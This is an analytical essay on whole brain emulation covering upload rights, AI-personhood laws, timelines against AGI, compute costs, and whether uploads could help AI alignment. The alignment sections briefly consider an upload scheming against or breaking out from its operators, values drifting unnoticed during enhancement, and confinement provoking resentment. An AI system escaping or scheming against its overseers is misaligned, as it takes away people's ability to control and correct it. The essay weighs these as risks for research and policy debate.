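Bostrom and Shulman warn that requiring consent isn't enough to prevent endless forced work. If employers want compliant workers, one unusually compliant person could agree to make millions of copies, and these could become an enormous exploited underclass even though every copy had consented. Hanson expects the same selection of workers to drive down wages. Because of this selection, Bostrom and Shulman want people to avoid making minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

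Protecting uploads could also leave humans worse off. If a government paid every person a basic income and uploads could copy themselves freely, the money would soon run out. Shulman and Bostrom note that people would probably accept limits on their own reproduction if they could have a baby every few minutes, so similar limits on uploads need not be unfair. They also propose a compromise over resources. Giving 99.99% to digital minds and 0.01% to humans would be almost as good for the digital minds as taking everything, and humans would still be far wealthier than they are now if digital minds made the economy vastly richer. It would be hard to make this arrangement last once humans were a tiny minority who thought and acted much more slowly.

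### What the law says

American law is moving in the opposite direction. Legislators in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). These laws mainly stop judges from recognising an AI as a person. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

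Debate over Idaho's 2022 law was mostly about rights for animals and the environment, whereas newer bills focus on AI. Some of the wording seems to cover uploads too. Tennessee's law took effect as Public Chapter 781 in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy's summary, the law excludes "a software program" and any type of machine from the definition of a "person".

The Ohio General Assembly's proposed law, *H. B. No. 469*, is more detailed. It defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" and declares all such systems nonsentient. If the bill were law and a married man in Ohio had himself uploaded, his upload could not be his wife's husband, own his house or keep any money it earned. Whoever ran the upload would be its legal "owner", responsible for any harm it did to others but with no duty under the bill to avoid harming it. Trau (2026),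 in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, suggests the bill is unlikely to pass this year.

The Regulatory Review objects that such laws settle the question permanently. Later legislatures could repeal them, but an upload that is not a legal person could neither sue nor vote for repeal. Voting rights call for particular care because a company could create as many voters as it could afford to run. AI Frontiers suggests banning only AI voting rather than every kind of legal status. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies should share a single vote with those copies, which would remove the incentive to make copies for an election without denying the copies protection from their owners.

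## Whether emulation can arrive before, or compete with, other AI

Some forecasters once expected emulation to produce human-level machine intelligence before other approaches did, because designing a mind from scratch seemed to require a theory of intelligence, while copying a brain doesn't.

According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom thought incremental progress could deliver the scanning, modelling and hardware needed for emulation by very roughly the middle of the century, but he considered AI the likelier route. The guide also reports a survey on which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Among participants at AGI conferences, 46% chose emulation, but none of the respondents from among the 100 most-cited authors in AI did.

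Hanson was more confident, telling The World Transformed that emulation would probably be the "route to broadly capable artificial intelligence". In a post on Overcoming Bias, he argued that minds, like cities, languages and legal codes, accumulate so many detailed adaptations that it makes more sense to adapt an existing one than to start again, and that the world economy is itself adapted to human minds. He also expected other AI to progress slowly and to reach human level centuries after emulation.

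Hanson was right that a new mind has to get a great deal of detail from somewhere, but AI developers found a cheaper source than brain scans. They train language models on human writing, from which the models learn much of what people know.

### Sandberg's 2014 model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated when emulation might arrive by running the same calculation 100,000 times with random inputs. Each run works as follows:

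1. Pick a level of detail, usually close to a detailed electrical model of each neuron. This sets the computing power needed.
2. Pick a budget for computers between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. Pick a future path for the price of computing, based on past prices and levelling off eventually. The hardware is ready when the budget can buy enough of it.
4. Pick a year within the next 30 when large-scale scanning research begins. Scanning is ready about ten years later, give or take ten.
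5. Pick a date when neuroscientists can turn a scan into a working model. This also counts from the start of the research, but with a spread of 30 years.
6. Emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready.

If emulation arrives at all, the median date was 2064, with only a 2.4% chance that it comes before 2040. In 20% of runs computers never became powerful enough, and the model leaves out other reasons brains might be impossible to emulate.

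Sandberg repeated the exercise with a different set of past prices, and with prices that never level off:

| Price of computing | Median date | Middle half of dates | How often hardware came last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, levelling off | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 56% |
| Older data, levelling off | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 32% |
| Steady exponential fall | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Usually |

Assuming endless progress gives the latest date because a steady exponential follows the long-term trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. Computing therefore gets cheaper more slowly in the decades that matter. The choice of curve alone moves the median date by half a century.

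The hardware part of the model is now out of date. Sandberg left out memory because he expected there to be enough of it years before there was enough processing power, but memory is the tighter limit on present chips. Even so, if an H100 costs about $30,000, the 20,000 chips in the middle estimate would cost $600 million, which is within his largest budget. If that estimate is right, a rich enough project could almost buy the hardware today, and the date of the first emulation depends mainly on scanning and neuroscience. Sandberg had no trend to extrapolate for those, and he says the model largely combines his own guesses.

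Which technology comes last also affects how much warning people would get. If it is hardware, researchers will emulate small animals years before they can afford to emulate a human. If it is neuroscience, a breakthrough could come suddenly, after decades of apparent failure, when computers are already cheap enough to run many copies of an emulated brain.

### More recent forecasts

Schons gives an optimistic date of the late 2040s for the first human emulation, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The first convincing mouse emulation would come in the 2030s and cost about $1 billion. Both estimates assume that researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval fish's, which Schons thinks could take three to eight years. The human date could slip by 20 to 50 years, to as late as the 2090s.

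Schons's estimate overlaps with Sandberg's range, but they differ on which requirement will be met last. In most of Sandberg's runs it is computing power, while Schons thinks it will be biological data. Schons's estimate is also for a generic human brain, so an upload of a particular person would presumably come later.

Neuroscientists are more pessimistic than Schons, who hopes for a human emulation around 2045. In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, their median dates for emulation were 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

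*Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms*, a January 2026 paper, gives an earlier date of around 2040. The date comes from counting the brain's proteins and other molecules and estimating how many operations each performs per second. At best, this method shows when computers might be powerful enough. It doesn't show when a brain could be scanned or when the rules a model needs would be known.

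### AI has moved faster

Opinion about when AGI would arrive changed abruptly in 2026. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes preparing an episode on why people expected AGI later, but the mood reversed as the research was ending. One example is the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who had dismissed AI agents in October 2025 and thought they needed another decade. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many experts began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability.

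These predictions could be wrong, and Wiblin also gives reasons why AGI may still be a long way off. But even if they are wrong by a decade, AGI would still arrive before emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, forecasts AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. For emulation to come first, AI progress would probably have to stall for decades, or emulation would need funding on the scale of AI's. AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while spending on emulation is probably in the low tens of millions.

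### Hanson's bets

Hanson has bet Matthew Barnett that brain emulations will come before "de novo" AGI, meaning AGI that isn't copied from a brain. Barnett put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. In autumn 2024, 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning.

Hanson made a similar bet with Joshua Fox at even odds and published the full terms. The stake is the value, at settlement, of $3,000 invested in a fund like the S&P 500. The bet is settled when machines of at least human-level general intelligence control more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting each human brain as a computer. Hanson wins if emulations, or AI closely based on them, control most of the machines' computing power. The bet is void if the terms no longer make sense by then.

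On these terms, AGI could arrive years before anyone wins the bet. If a brain has about the computing power of one H100, as Carlsmith's estimate implies, the machines would need more than eight billion H100-equivalents. The LessWrong analysis cites a forecast of 40 million worldwide by the end of 2026, about 1/200 of that number. Hanson could therefore win even if emulations arrived after AGI, but only if people chose to run emulations instead of other AI on most of those chips.

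### What the same chips could do instead

It is hard to see how emulations would compete with other AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* assumes that one copy of a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models available) runs on 8 to 16 H100 chips. The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could therefore run 1,250 to 2,500 copies, or 200 if future models need 100 chips each. These figures understate the models' advantage, because one copy can usually answer many people at once.

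The gap is wider for a specific task. A 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, a model's output would cost 3 to 9 cents. An emulated person who took three hours to write the memo would use $120,000 of computing, over a million times as much. A model that reasons at length before answering might produce a hundred times as many tokens, but the emulation would still cost more than 10,000 times as much.

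Cheaper chips wouldn't close this gap, because they would make AI cheaper too. Emulation would have to become efficient faster than AI does, and it starts at a disadvantage because a faithful copy inherits the brain's constraints. The brain evolved from living cells, its signals travel slowly, and much of its work goes into running a body. Distilling the emulation into a smaller network might save a great deal of computation, but engineers designing an AI for the same job would not have to preserve a human way of thinking.

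This comparison assumes that AI can do the work. Where it can't, hiring a living person is still far cheaper than running an emulation. Emulations would therefore lose to people before AGI, and to both people and AI after it. According to the analysis, they are unlikely ever to compete for ordinary cognitive work. That is a strong claim about a technology nobody has built, but an employer would need an unusual reason to choose an emulation.

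### When only a particular person will do

The best reply is that some people want a particular human rather than cognitive work in general. Hiring that person is still cheaper than emulating them if they are alive and available, but is impossible if they have died.

A widow who talked to her husband's upload for an hour a week, at $40,000 an hour, would spend about $2.1 million a year. Storing his 2 petabytes between visits would add $40,000 a month at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month. A language model trained on his letters and recordings would cost almost nothing by comparison, and many families might be satisfied with it, although it would lack any memories he never recorded.

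If the husband wants to go on living and believes that the upload would be him, he won't see the language model as a substitute for uploading, even though an AI could do his old job for a few cents.

Competition from AI therefore weakens the case for uploads as workers much more than the case for uploading as a way to survive. However, it also removes the investors who might have paid for the first scans, hoping to rent out the copies. Patients, families, charities or governments would have to pay instead, which they might be able to afford if AGI made them much richer.

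### How AI would speed up emulation

AI already speeds up the tracing of neurons, and AGI could probably take over nearly all the tracing, data analysis and experimental design. But it could not greatly speed up cell growth or the soaking of chemicals into tissue. Schons expects AI to give extraordinary help with some steps but doubts that the gains will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps.

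*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how long the physical work would take if AGI arrived tomorrow:

| Step | Months | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the update rules | 3–12 | Each batch of cultured neurons takes one to three months to mature, and researchers would need two to four batches |
| Scan, emulate and test a mouse | 2–4 | Each failed attempt costs weeks or months |
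| Scan a human | 2–4 | Fixing, staining, expanding and imaging the tissue |

The steps have to happen mostly in this order, because a mouse test means little without the update rules, and nobody should destroy a human brain before the method works in mice. Together they take 7 to 20 months. The analysis gives about six months as the minimum, if everything works the first time and somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment, and more than a year as a realistic estimate.

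The process also takes considerable labour. In one version, technicians or robots divide the brain into 1.2 million cubic-millimetre blocks and spend about an hour and a half handling each. That comes to 1.8 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 1,000 people.

A year is better read as a minimum than as a forecast. Somebody would have to commit money and machines to emulation while AGI was creating many other uses for both. Testing could also take longer than the time listed in the table, because checking the update rules over one year of an emulation's experience takes ten weeks even at five times human speed.

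On the other hand, very capable AI might find shortcuts. If it could simulate the chemistry of learning accurately, researchers might need only one batch of cultured neurons to check the results. According to the analysis, a radically better scanner is doubtful because any method has to extract petabytes of detail from throughout one person's brain, though by its own account the analysis did not examine the alternatives closely.

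By the same analysis, preparing early would save little time. All the field's work before AGI might shorten the later work by two weeks if AGI is three years away, or by three months if it is 20 years away. An extra $100 million would contribute only three to nine days of that, because AGI would quickly redo or surpass most of the earlier research. These are guesses, and a finished mouse connectome with the right molecular labels could be worth more.

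### Whether brain research speeds up AI

Emulation research could also help other AI arrive first. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a project solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would mostly advance AI, because extracting some of the brain's abilities is much easier than copying a whole person.

The LessWrong analysis tries to put a number on this effect for an investment of $100 million. It multiplies two shares:

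- **Neuroscience's share of AI progress**, about 3%.
- **The investment's share of a year's relevant neuroscience**, about 7%, given spending of $1–2 billion a year.

The product is 0.21%, and 0.21% of a year is about 0.8 days. The length of time until AGI cancels out, because if AGI is twice as far away, neuroscience has twice as long to contribute but the $100 million is half as large a share of total spending. With lower and higher guesses for the two shares, the estimate ranges from 0.2 to 4 days.

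The 3% is the weakest number. It rests partly on a list of 20 important ideas in AI, of which only two clearly drew on neuroscience: the neural network, from 1958, and the convolutional network, an image-recognition design from 1989. Another five are loosely connected to neuroscience, and the other 13, including the transformer design behind today's language models, have no connection. The list and the calculation come from an appendix written mostly by the AI model Claude, and someone else might classify several of the ideas differently.

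Past ideas may also be a poor guide if AI development stalls and the missing insight is in the brain. The analysis considers a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that brings AGI forward by five years. The average gain would then be one year per decade, or 10% instead of 3%, which raises the estimate to between two and three days.

Even this averages over very different kinds of work. Better stains and faster microscopes would do little for anyone training a language model. Research into update rules is more likely to help, because an AI developer could use a good learning rule long before anyone had a brain scan to apply it to.

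## Whether emulation would make advanced AI safer

Emulations might be worth building if they made other AI less dangerous, even if their work never covered their cost. The main worry is that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might pursue goals that nobody meant to give it. Researchers call the problem of giving it the right goals "alignment". An accurate upload would have human goals from the start because it would be a copy of a human. Some people therefore want uploads to do alignment research, some want to enhance an upload until it becomes the superintelligence, and others would study one as a working example of human values.

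### Running trusted researchers faster

Most plans for making AI safe try to slow AI down or help alignment researchers get more done. The host of *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* saw another option in davidad's plan, which was to upload the researchers and run them faster. OpenAI had proposed building an automated alignment researcher from AI models, but this would require trusting an AI to make AI trustworthy. An upload of a person with a long record of good judgement might avoid that problem. Sandberg added in the discussion that people roughly understand human minds, which usually go wrong in recognisably human ways.

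Hardware limits how much this could achieve. About 1% of the 40 million H100-equivalents forecast for the end of 2026 could run 20 uploads at five times human speed. They would do about as much thinking as 100 people and cost $7 billion a year, enough to pay 17,500 living researchers $400,000 each. The one real advantage of speed is that an upload could follow a single line of thought faster than a living researcher, but a factor of five is modest.

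Although davidad's uploads would probably be unable to learn, davidad suggested they might still be useful if "factored cognition" works. This is the hypothesis that people can split a hard problem into small tasks and give each to a fresh copy, which passes on its results and needs no memory of the other tasks.

Two people guessed how long each copy would need to last in the replies to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. One gave a chance of more than 20% that copies lasting six months could "save the world in 5 years". The other, who wrote the post, was very doubtful about two-minute copies, thought five to ten hours might be plausible, and guessed that a month would probably be enough. A 30-second copy couldn't judge other copies' work well, so the group would either accept some terrible ideas or reject nearly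 everything.

The author also suggested investigating this without uploads, by finding scientists who solved a problem in six months and asking whether colleagues who received the best possible briefing at month three could have solved it in another four and a half months. If the answer is usually no, even long-lived copies would struggle. A frozen emulation would do worse, since it might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

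Emulations might also be hard to trust. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* includes the objection that even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in conditions no human has faced. The copy might wake to find that the scan had killed its original and that other copies were already at work. An imperfect copy could be "effectively drunk or insane". Developers can also inspect the internal states of language models, and will have spent far more effort on testing them than on testing emulations.

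The point about inspection is weaker than it looks, because engineers could also record every spike in an emulation, and recording every number inside a language model has not enabled anyone to explain how it reaches its answers. The point about testing seems right, because developers can train and compare many language models but would have only a few uploads, each from a scan that destroyed a brain.

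Someone also has to volunteer for that scan. One commenter on davidad's plan expected volunteers to be unusual people, possibly dangerous fanatics. Others replied that explorers and soldiers have accepted very high risks of death, and that someone dying of cancer would have little to lose. But the volunteers would also have to be excellent alignment researchers, and there are few of those.

Davidad no longer pursues uploading, partly out of doubt that it would save the world even if the uploads could learn. According to the introduction to *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, davidad has since become more hopeful about working with AI systems, believing that some are already aligned enough.

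### Enhancing an upload

Commenters on davidad's plan disagreed about whether faster researchers would be enough to solve alignment. One thought that an ordinary research community could solve it in a hundred years, if it is solvable at all. (At five times human speed, that would take 20 calendar years.) Another expected the same community to settle on a plausible solution that didn't work, and to kill everyone by using it.

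Anyone who shares the second view needs smarter researchers, and an upload might be easier to improve than a living person. Programmers could add neurons to a copy, test it, and restore the previous version if something went wrong. If the upload kept its values throughout, the result would be a superintelligence that cared about people.

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* offers an "existence proof" that a more capable mind can be aligned with a less capable one. If a person's emulation runs much faster than the person, and the two treat each other decently, the emulation has no obvious reason to scheme against its original.

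This is a good answer to anyone who thinks alignment is impossible in principle. But it applies to a faster mind, and enhancement would have to produce a smarter one, which means changing how the brain model works rather than just running it at higher speed. Small chemical changes already alter people's personalities, and a large increase in intelligence would be a far bigger intervention. Its effects might also be harder to interpret than the effects of changing an AI whose structure engineers had chosen.

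Enhancing the upload slowly would help, but small risks add up. If each of 50 enhancements had a 1% chance of damaging the upload's values without anyone noticing, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 40%. Backups would help only if someone realized that one needed to be restored. The enhanced upload might sincerely approve of its new values, and slower humans might be unable to follow its reasons. Some changes might also be improvements, just as most adults are glad not to have the values they had at five, so the overseers would have to distinguish growth from damage in a mind more capable than their own.

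The values also have to come from the brain in the first place. If modellers use machine learning to fill in what the scan doesn't show, the result might behave like the person for 30 seconds and then drift as its artificial learning rules take effect. Enhancing the emulation would then build on those errors.

Choosing a good person to upload doesn't remove the danger either, because people with great power over others have often abused it. Enhancing many uploads who could restrain one another would be safer than enhancing one, though each would need its own 20,000 chips or more.

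An upload's safety also depends on how its operators treat it. The existence proof comes with a concession that an emulation might try to break out if its original forced it to work constantly for no reward. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that AI development should avoid both creating dangerous systems and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. With an upload, these aims can conflict. Confining it, watching its thoughts and resetting it would make it safer in the short run, but would also give it a reason to resent its operators.

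All this would take time, and a rival that didn't care about keeping a mind human could move faster by improving ordinary AI. The plan therefore seems to require a worldwide moratorium on AI development until the enhanced uploads are ready.

### Studying an upload's values

An upload might be useful even if it did no work. Researchers could give it the same moral dilemma a thousand times, silencing a different group of neurons each time, to see which groups changed its answer. They can't do that with a living person. They would need only a few uploads, so the hourly cost would matter less. However, one person's values might be unrepresentative, and each extra person would mean another destructive scan.

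Evidence about human values is easier to get from sources other than emulation. Language models have learned a great deal about these values from human writing, and researchers can interview living people or observe them in experiments. These sources aren't perfect substitutes for emulation, because a model can predict what people say about kindness without containing whatever makes people kind. But neuroscientists would probably learn how the relevant brain circuits work long before anyone completed an upload.

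An upload would have a clearer advantage if researchers wanted to know what people would value after years of careful reflection. But this reflection is also the hardest thing to emulate, because the emulation would need accurate rules for how experience changes the brain over those years. Nobody could check the result against the original person.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes favours studying the source of human drives, including compassion, a narrower project that doesn't require an upload. He thinks these drives originate in what he calls the "Steering Subsystem", which contains a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. Specialist laboratories carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, so covering them all would take centuries. A connectome could show which groups are most worth studying. Byrnes hopes for a basic human connectome around 2040, or 2050 if money is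 short, and expects researchers to need years to make sense of it.

Studying the brain one group of neurons at a time seems more promising than waiting for a whole upload, because researchers would learn something from each group they understood. But engineers who knew how a brain produces compassion would still have to work out how to make an AI keep it while becoming more intelligent.

### The case that the research does net harm

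The author of the net-harm post accepts that a true human upload would probably be worth its risks. The objection is to what researchers would produce on the way:

1. Some parts of the brain are much harder to emulate than others, so researchers will succeed with them at different times.
2. Long before a full upload works, there will be partial emulations, such as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, and methods for making more.
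3. If a full upload could do something important that existing AI can't, some of that ability will already be present in the partial emulations.
4. AI companies are very good at turning such knowledge into powerful systems, and they don't need the parts that make a mind humane.

Brain-like AI would then arrive before uploads, and it would lack human values. According to this argument, emulation research does harm until it is almost finished, and most projects are never finished.

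The post also considers ways to avoid this problem. A secret project would probably leak, because it would need many people for many years. Researchers could try to copy a brain without understanding it, but they would still have to build and test small models to make progress. They could leave out the update rules, but an upload that is accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as a language model, and those already exist. There is also demand for partial results. Flourish, a company that reportedly has $500 million in funding, is looking for the brain's "core algorithm".

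The record of neuroscience doesn't settle the matter. The estimate that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by 0.8 days relies on how little AI has borrowed from neuroscience so far. The post accepts that AI has borrowed little, but attributes this to neuroscience not having advanced far enough to offer much. That is a fair reply, but it makes the argument hard to test, since the predicted harm appears only once a project is close to success.

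One commenter answered that AI companies are improving their systems without brain research. The commenter argued that these companies will build advanced AI anyway unless governments ban it, and that under a ban, emulation is the safest thing to fund. The author replied that emulation research under a ban would in effect be AGI research. The author also considered the commenter's position contradictory, because if uploads are supposed to rescue us by doing something AI can't, the project must put that ability into a computer, where others could take it.

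The reply works well against anyone who wants uploads for their intelligence, but less well against someone who wants them for their trustworthiness. An upload no cleverer than existing AI could still be valuable if people had better reason to trust it. If AI were already that clever, the partial emulations developed along the way might give AI companies little that they lacked.

Byrnes agrees with the post about projects that aim for a full human upload, but not about connectomics. He thinks AI developers would most want the learning algorithm of the cortex. A connectome is a snapshot, so it shows little about how the cortex learns, and neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex. The post's author partly accepts this but still expects a published connectome to make partial emulations significantly easier to build.

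Partial progress could also help with safety. A commenter on *Digital people could make AI safer* thought that uploads would probably come too late, but that the neuroscience behind them might produce fast brain–computer interfaces much sooner, which could help with alignment. So whether a project is harmful depends a good deal on what it studies first.

### What $100 million would buy

The analysis on LessWrong roughly estimates how much a $100 million investment in emulation, made before AGI, would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). The estimate assumes uploads could help only during a moratorium on AI, because otherwise AI would outclass them before they were ready.

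| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that uploads are useful for safety in a way nothing cheaper is | 10% |
| Chance of a moratorium, if they are useful | 10% |
| Cut in existential risk if uploads arrive before the moratorium ends | 10 percentage points |
| Extra chance that they arrive in time because of the investment | 0.3% |

The first two inputs give a 1% chance of a world in which uploads matter. Multiplying all four gives three in a million, or 0.03 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). That is 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. Smaller grants do more per dollar because a tiny field can't absorb money quickly. The estimate is 1.5 basis points per billion for a $10 million grant and 0.05 for a $1 billion grant.

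The 0.3% has the longest derivation. It starts from the estimate that $100 million would bring uploads forward by at most about nine days, or 0.3 months. Those nine days matter only if the moratorium would have collapsed during them. If uploads take T months to build and the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, the chance that arriving Δ months sooner makes the difference is

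e^(−hT) × (1 − e^(−hΔ))

With T at 12 and Δ at 0.3, this peaks at only 0.9%, when the moratorium lasts a year on average. It is about 0.2% for an average of three months, 0.4% for five years and 0.1% for 20 years. The analysis uses 0.3% because the moratorium is unlikely to be the ideal length.

Since the inputs multiply, doubling any of them doubles the answer. What matters is how far each could reasonably move. A supporter might change them like this:

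| Change | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 |
| Uploads are 50% likely to be useful | 1.5 |
| A moratorium is 50% likely | 1.5 |
| Uploads cut existential risk by 30 percentage points | 0.9 |
| The money saves six months, and the moratorium lasts five years on average | 7.8 |

The result is most sensitive to the timing input. The first two chances can rise at most tenfold, to 100%, but saving six months instead of nine days raises the extra chance 26-fold, from 0.3% to 7.8%. All the changes together give 585 basis points per billion dollars, nearly 2,000 times the original answer, so the calculation is more useful for finding where people disagree than for deciding what to fund.

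Six months is twice the most that the analysis expects from the whole field's work before AGI, even with $3 billion of spending over 20 years. A supporter may be right that it takes years to train people and get a scanning method working, and that AGI couldn't skip all of the physical testing, but six months is still a lot to expect from $100 million.

A supporter could also object that a moratorium might begin before AGI exists. Researchers would then have to build uploads without its help, which might take 20 years instead of one, but early work would be less likely to become obsolete. The benefit of early work would depend heavily on how long the moratorium lasted. Suppose the $100 million saved a full year. If the moratorium lasted 20 years on average, the extra chance of having uploads in time would be 1.8%, six times the original figure. If it lasted five years on average, the extra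 chance would be only about 0.3%, because the moratorium would probably collapse long before the uploads were ready.

The calculation also leaves out any harm from speeding up AI. If the same $100 million brings AGI forward by 0.8 days, its benefit of 0.03 basis points disappears if having AGI a year sooner adds more than about 0.14 percentage points to existential risk. Many people who want a moratorium would say that losing a year adds much more risk than that. If the research saves six months on uploads, the supporter's figure, the break-even point rises to about 3.6 percentage points per year, but research that good would probably also bring AGI forward by more than 0.8 days.
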